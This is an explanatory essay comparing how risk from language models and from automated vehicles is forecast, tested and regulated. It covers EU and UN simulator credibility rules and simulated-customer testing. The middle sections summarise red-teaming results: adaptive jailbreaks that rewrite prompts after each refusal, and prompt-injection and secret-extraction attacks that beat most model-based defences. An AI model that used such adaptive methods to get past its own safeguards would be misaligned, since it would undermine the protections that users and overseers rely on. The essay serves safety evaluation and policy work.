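They then take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. If these points lie on a straight line, they can extend the line to predict the highest score in a much larger set of prompts.

Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful response, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1% chance. The line then predicts about 4.6% for the worst of 10,000 and 13% for the worst of 100,000. A developer could anticipate the risk before any test prompt regularly produced a harmful response.

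Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings for this kind of forecast, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they make a model look safer than it is.

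Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test, the researchers counted any response that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would produce such a response more than half the time.

The forecasts assume that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same source and differ only in number. This was true by design in the experiments, because one model wrote all the prompts for a substance from the same instruction. Jones and colleagues warn that real adversaries may change their prompts in response to the model, which the experiments did not cover.

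### The mileage argument for cars

Engineers had already done similar calculations for automated vehicles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. If the cars have no fatal crashes, the distance is:

miles = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − failure rate per mile)

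For 95% confidence, this gives 275 million miles, which a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would cover in about 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to record about 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years.

The same formula gives 299 clean prompts for a harm rate of 1%, and about 300,000 for 1 in 100,000. A program could run 300,000 test conversations fairly quickly, so chatbot developers can collect trials far more easily than car developers can.

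In one respect, driving on public roads measures real risk better than test conversations do. Cars on ordinary routes encounter rain, cyclists and bad drivers about as often as other traffic there does, so their crash rate already reflects how common those hazards are. A tester who writes 300,000 prompts has to decide how many will be attacks, and the failure rate depends on that decision.

Car developers can avoid some of the driving by using the risk formula. They simulate each kind of situation and combine its failure rate with records of how often it occurs. This works reasonably well if the situations keep occurring about as often as they did in the records.

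### Weather does not adapt, but attackers do

The main objection to borrowing this approach is that attackers respond to the system they attack. When an attack works on a chatbot, people share it and use it more, whereas ice doesn't become more common because a car brakes badly on it. A high failure probability can therefore increase exposure, but the formula treats the two as independent.

Fixing a failure can also change exposure, because attackers, unlike natural hazards, can respond by switching methods. Suppose 90% of attackers use method A, which succeeds 20% of the time, and 10% use method B, which succeeds 15% of the time. Overall, 19.5% of attacks succeed. The developer then reduces A's success rate to 1%. If attackers kept using the same methods, the overall rate would fall to 2.4%, a reduction of 88%. If they all switched to B, it would fall to 15%, a reduction of only 23%.

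Tests with fixed attacks leave out this adaptation too. *The Attacker Moves Second* examined 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two defences that use extra instructions to keep a model on its task let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but more than 95% of adapted attacks.

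More recent studies have found the same pattern. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the AI4I study, ready-made templates succeeded in at most 0.2% of about 50,000 attempts on each Claude model. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from a program that rewrote its prompts after each refusal, and these usually took no more than one or two rewrites.

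*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences with low failure rates against fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive ones. The gap is partly because the fixed attacks covered 420 cases, while the adaptive ones covered 40 that the researchers had picked out as vulnerable.

Some defences withstand attacks that adapt to them. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences with a program that tried to make models reveal secrets and learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. The program eventually beat every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. A filter written in ordinary code, which checked each response before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Code can check for a known secret much more easily than for dangerous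 advice, so this result may not extend to other kinds of harm. And because each attack built on earlier ones, the 15,000 attacks provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent trials would.

A developer can still use measured past exposure as a starting point. Many attackers only copy published attacks, and the number of these attackers may change slowly enough to track. For attackers who adapt, it is safer to calculate the risk at several plausible levels of exposure and to use the success rate of the best attack found instead of the average.

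The objection applies to any system that people attack, not only to chatbots. Someone who alters a road sign to fool a car can also study the car and try again, so records of past traffic are of little use in estimating that risk. Past conversations are a more reasonable guide to a chatbot's accidental failures, although developers still need to collect newer conversations as people find new uses for the product.

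## How vehicle regulators decide whether simulation evidence counts

A car company that wants simulated tests to count as evidence of safety has to convince a regulator that its simulator is good enough. In the European Union, that regulator is a type-approval authority, the national body that has to certify a type of vehicle before a company can sell it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for driverless vehicles. It describes a credibility assessment, a structured check that a simulation is good enough for the decision it supports.

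The assessment covers the simulator rather than the car. It produces an "envelope", the range of conditions in which the company may use simulated runs as evidence. A simulated pass outside that range shouldn't count.

According to *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), guidance from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, comparing simulated runs with real ones is only part of the assessment. Real data is hard to get, so companies can compare only a limited number of situations with reality, and there are too many kinds of simulator to set a meaningful pass mark for each. The authority therefore also examines how the company built the simulator, who runs it and how wrong its results could be. The guidance isn't binding, and companies can comply in other ways.

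The European Commission amended the regulation in March 2026 but left the credibility assessment unchanged. The amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), mainly adds rules for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself through a car park to a space. The EU had capped registrations at 1,500 driverless vehicles of each type a year, and the Commission wanted these rules in place before lifting that cap for valet parking.

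### The assessment of a parking simulator

Suppose a company wants to use simulation to show that its self-parking car stops for a child who walks out from behind a pillar. The numbers below are invented, but the steps come from the regulation and the guidance.

The company first states what the simulator is for and where it stops being accurate. It might claim accuracy at up to 10 km/h on dry, level concrete, but not on ramps or in rain. Ciuffo and colleagues describe four uses, from helping engineers develop the car to replacing physical tests altogether. This company wants the third, replacing some of the physical tests.

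The assessment needs to be more thorough when a simulator error would have worse consequences and when the decision relies more on the simulator. An error here could kill a child. If the company also has plenty of track data for the same situation, the simulator has little influence on the decision. The case for a full assessment is strongest when the company has no other data, because the decision then effectively depends on the simulator alone.

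The company then has to keep every version of the simulator that produced evidence, and be able to trace each result to the version and settings used. To rate how similar a version is to an earlier one, the guidance borrows a 0-to-4 scale that NASA developed after the Space Shuttle Columbia accident. A nearly identical version scores 4, while a new or heavily altered one scores 1. A company that replaces its simulated laser scanner therefore can't rely on the old simulator's record.

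The data behind the simulator must also be documented. Ciuffo and colleagues point out that a simulator can't be more accurate than the measurements it is based on. They also recommend checking it on situations other than those used to tune it, since it may match little beyond the tuning data.

The people who check and run the simulator need suitable training, which the guidance says should include recognising unrealistic results. The regulation is ambiguous about who judges their competence. It says that the authority "may not substitute its judgment" on staff "with that of the manufacturer", which could mean either that the authority can't overrule the manufacturer or that the authority can't simply defer to the manufacturer.

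Verification checks that the program calculates what its designers intended. For example, a simulator that checks for contact only ten times a second could miss a pedestrian who brushes the bumper between two checks, since a car at 10 km/h moves 28 cm in that time. Engineers can repeat the run with ever shorter intervals until the result stops changing.

The engineers also vary the inputs to find out which matter most. In this example, braking a tenth of a second later adds 28 cm to the stopping distance, while weakening the brakes from 5 to 4 m/s² adds 19 cm. The engineers should therefore measure the delay especially carefully.

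### Comparing the simulator with a real car

Ciuffo and colleagues suggest comparing the whole simulator with the real car in three steps. In our example, a person first drives the real car past a dummy child, the simulated car follows the same recorded path, and engineers compare the raw sensor readings. They then compare what the driving software detects in each set of readings. Finally, the software drives both cars. If the results differ only in this last step, the fault probably lies in the simulated brakes, steering or timing, not the sensors.

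The simplest simulated sensors take a list of nearby objects straight from the simulator, so they can't be used to test whether the software would overlook a child who is in plain view. The guidance recommends the most realistic sensor models wherever detection is critical.

The company also has to choose a measure of agreement, and some of the measures in the guidance can mislead. For example, a correlation near 1 suggests good agreement, but a simulated car that is always 0.3 m farther from the child than the real one scores exactly 1. The guidance's formula also gives a score of 1 to a simulated car that steers left whenever the real one steers right, because it removes the minus sign. The guidance also lists the largest error at any moment, which would reveal both faults.

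The guidance also suggests statistical tests, which start by assuming that the simulator is accurate and look for evidence against this. Suppose the simulated car stops 1.0 m from the child, while the real car stops 0.7 m from the dummy on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m. The usual test calculates:

t = (real average − simulated value) × √(number of real runs) ÷ standard deviation

With three track runs, t is −1.7. The limit at the usual 5% level is ±4.3, so the simulator passes. With ten runs, t is −3.2 and the limit is ±2.3, so the simulator fails. The simulator is equally wrong in both cases, but it passes when the company does less testing.

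A company can avoid this by setting a tolerance in advance, such as 0.2 m, and running enough track tests to show that the difference is smaller. The regulation requires the company to justify its tolerance but doesn't set one.

The last step is to estimate the uncertainty in the results and add a safety margin. In the example, the real car stops on average 0.3 m closer to the child than the simulated one. If the real distances follow a bell curve, a simulated gap of 1.0 m leaves about a 1-in-100 chance that the real car reaches the child, and a gap of 1.2 m reduces this to about 1 in 740. The company might count any simulated run that ends closer than 1.2 m as a failure. But ten track runs can't confirm that a bell curve is accurate for such rare cases, so the company might want a larger margin.

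### What the authority tests itself

The company presents all this in a "simulation handbook". The authority has to assess the handbook, but it can choose whether to test the simulator against physical runs.

The authority has less choice about testing the car. The European Commission's regulation doesn't allow approval based on simulation alone, even if the simulator gets the highest score in every part of the assessment. The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, and it chooses the combinations of conditions, such as the car's speed and the position of the obstacle.

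The European Commission's 2026 amendment lists eight places to put an obstacle when testing valet parking, including behind a curve and near the top of a downward ramp. The test covers each of these places that exists in the car park. The car has to stop for the obstacle and continue once someone removes it.

The company specifies the size of the obstacle, which represents the smallest pedestrian or other vulnerable road user that the system can detect. A system that can't detect toddlers could therefore be tested with an obstacle the size of an older child. The amendment separately requires the car to avoid all collisions with people in its path, and the authority can demand extra tests. An alert official could use these provisions to catch the problem, but one who ran only the listed tests might miss it.

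### Reports after the car is on sale

The EU rules also require in-service monitoring, which tracks how the cars perform in real use. The company must report without delay any crash that causes injury or serious damage, and must report certain other safety problems within a month. Once a year, it must also report how often each event on a longer list happened per hour or kilometre. The list includes emergency manoeuvres that avoided a collision, so the authority also learns about some near misses.

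The yearly report has to show that the cars' real performance is consistent with what the authority assessed before they went on sale. This directly checks the approval, including any part that relied on simulation.

It could take years to detect a difference in deaths. The regulation's example of a safety target is one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the formula from the mileage argument, a company would need about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars met that target. If 100,000 cars each parked themselves for ten minutes a day, that would take about five years. The less serious events should reveal a problem sooner, but the company collects and summarises the data. The authority can ask for the figures behind the summary.

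### The global rules of June 2026

The EU's approach now has a global counterpart. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum that writes common vehicle standards approved two parallel regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* calls them the first global regulations for such systems. There are two because countries certify vehicles in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, while the global technical regulation falls under a separate agreement that also includes the United States.

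Regulation No. 185 will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object. The United Nations (2026) gave them six months to object in a notice dated 30 July 2026.

Both documents rely on a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. The law firm Sidley's summary of the draft technical regulation, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), says the draft sets no single performance score that every vehicle must reach. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records Japan's co-chair of the drafting group telling a March meeting that the drafts depend more on the safety case, the company's safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

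The evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the relevant paragraphs of Regulation No. 185, though Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage and so has an interest in making the requirements sound demanding. Under these paragraphs, a company seeking approval must explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets" behind its claim to have covered the operational design domain. Assessors then judge whether the three kinds of test together cover enough to support the safety case.

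Adding up coverage from different kinds of tests can hide gaps. Suppose a company tests rain only in simulation and darkness only on the track. It has covered both conditions but has never tested the car on a rainy night. Pair coverage, which measures how many combinations of two conditions have been tested together, would reveal the gap.

An amendment proposed in June, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), also requires the company to document each simulator's scope and identify its limitations. If a simulator can't reproduce wet roads, for example, the company will need track or road tests in wet conditions.

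Assessors can run confirmatory tests to check the company's evidence. According to draft explanations on GlobalAutoRegs, they can change the starting conditions or ranges of a scenario the company has already run, including at or beyond the edge of the operational design domain. This makes it harder for a company to pass by preparing for a known set of tests, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests.

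But GlobalAutoRegs records that these tests may be virtual and use the company's own simulator. Such a test can show that the company picked only favourable scenarios, but not that the simulated brakes are stronger than the real ones, because the new run uses the same simulated brakes. Finding that error takes a physical test or an independent simulator.

Monitoring continues after approval here too. The rules require companies to report serious events and to equip vehicles to record safety data. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* says these reports create a "regulatory feedback loop".

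### Who decides what is reasonable

One of the paragraphs Foretellix quotes requires the tests in a safety case to provide "reasonable coverage" of foreseeable conditions. The company proposes both the measure of coverage and the target, and the choice of measure can matter more than the amount of testing. In the pedestrian study described earlier, the tests covered every individual value but less than 7% of the possible combinations. Two assessors could reach opposite verdicts on the same tests if one accepted coverage of individual values and the other insisted on coverage of combinations.

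When countries recognise each other's approvals, one authority's decision to accept simulation evidence affects them all. If one authority is easier to satisfy than the rest, companies have a reason to apply there. Common guidance would help, but the official interpretation document is still a draft. The forum could adopt it in March 2027, about two months after the regulation is due to take effect (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026).

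Some basic questions about simulators are also unsettled. Participants at a workshop on using virtual tests in other UN vehicle rules considered a proposal based on Regulation No. 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the outstanding issues included what qualifications assessors need, how to define levels of credibility, and how to handle uncertainty and safety margins. Companies have the most room to assess themselves favorably on these issues.

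Some discretion is justified because a fixed list of tests suitable for a parking system would be of little use for a robotaxi, and a company can design its car to pass a fixed list. AAMVA (2026), the association of American motor vehicle administrators, supported the draft technical regulation's focus on performance over prescriptive requirements.

Scoring systems can make these judgements look more exact than they are. One system in the guidance rates a simulator from 0 to 3 in six categories and reports the lowest, average and highest scores. A simulator that scored 3 in five categories and 0 for its comparison with reality would average 2.5. An authority should pay more attention to the lowest score, which would be 0, than to the average. Ciuffo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can measure credibility directly. Good records and trained staff make errors less likely, but they aren't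 evidence that a simulated crash would happen on a road.

### What EU law requires of attack tests on AI models

EU law has no comparable procedure for tests of language models. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, but it sets no method for showing that an attack that succeeds in a test would also work on a product. The requirement applies to the model, whereas a vehicle approval covers the driving system as installed in a particular type of vehicle.

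The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers, which independent experts drew up in 2025, comes closer. Under the code, model evaluations should have external validity, meaning that their results are a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A credibility assessment is meant to establish the same thing. But the code gives developers more freedom in how they establish it, and they can release a model without an authority first approving it or witnessing any tests.

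### The same assessment for simulated customers

Suppose a company tests a customer-service agent with simulated customers and wants an outsider to accept the result. The table applies the main items of the vehicle assessment to this test.

| Item | What outsiders can examine | What usually only the developer holds |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and scope | Tasks in public tests such as τ-bench | Which release decisions depend on the result |
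| Version records | Model names in published studies | Exact models, instructions and settings behind each internal result |
| Data | Public chats such as WildChat | Conversations with the product's own customers |
| Staff | Little beyond published author lists | Who designed the test and read the transcripts |
| Verification | Code of free tools such as Petri | Error rates of its own simulators and judges |
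| Comparison with reality | Studies with paid participants | Results with real customers |
| Uncertainty | Differences between published simulators | Variation between repeated runs of its own test |
| Monitoring after release | Complaints, incident reports and donated transcripts | Failure rates across all conversations |

Published user simulators have been validated for only a narrow range of conditions. Zhou and colleagues' comparison covered only cooperative customers of an online shop and an airline. A bank that used the same simulators would be using them in conditions that nobody had checked, much as a carmaker would be if it tested motorway driving with a simulator validated only for parking.

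The EU's vehicle rules require a company to be able to repeat a simulated run exactly, even if the simulator contains random elements. Even a careful developer may be unable to do this if it uses another company's language model as the simulated customer and the supplier later updates or withdraws the model. Stored transcripts show what happened, but they don't let anyone test a new agent under the same conditions. An open-weight simulator would solve this problem because the developer can keep a copy.

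The developer could copy verification fairly easily by connecting the simulated customer to a scripted agent and checking that the customer follows its instructions. In the refund task described earlier, the customer was never supposed to accept a cancellation. Before testing any real agent, the developer could have the script offer a cancellation 100 times and count how often the customer accepts.

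The comparison with people is harder to interpret. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the most favourable simulator overstated the agent's success rate by 14.2 percentage points. A developer who wanted at least 60% success with people could add this margin and require 74.2% in simulation.

That margin assumes the gap will be the same for the next agent, but the study tested only GPT-5.2. A new agent might ask more questions, which simulated customers would answer but people could find tiresome. The gap would then grow, and the developer would learn this only by testing the new agent with people. Crash simulators have a similar problem when a company changes its driving software, but physical laws stay the same from one version to the next. No comparable laws constrain how a simulated customer responds to a new agent.

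Even a good match between simulated and past users would be weak support for a simulation of deliberate attacks, because real attackers can use methods that the simulation doesn't include. An assessor could still check whether the simulated attacker is too weak by testing whether it misses flaws that people have already found in the product.

Confirmatory tests should also work for chatbots. The developer would have to hand over the full list of its simulated conversations. An outside assessor could then choose some, including ones that passed, change the customer's goal or manner, and run them on the product. The assessor would need to recruit people to play the customer in some of these tests.

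After release, the developer could compare its forecast with the failure rate in real conversations, as OpenAI did voluntarily for GPT-5.4. A rule modelled on the EU's yearly vehicle reports would require this comparison from every developer and let an authority ask for the data behind it. The authority would also need to check the grader on a sample of conversations, because the comparison doesn't test whether the grader is accurate.
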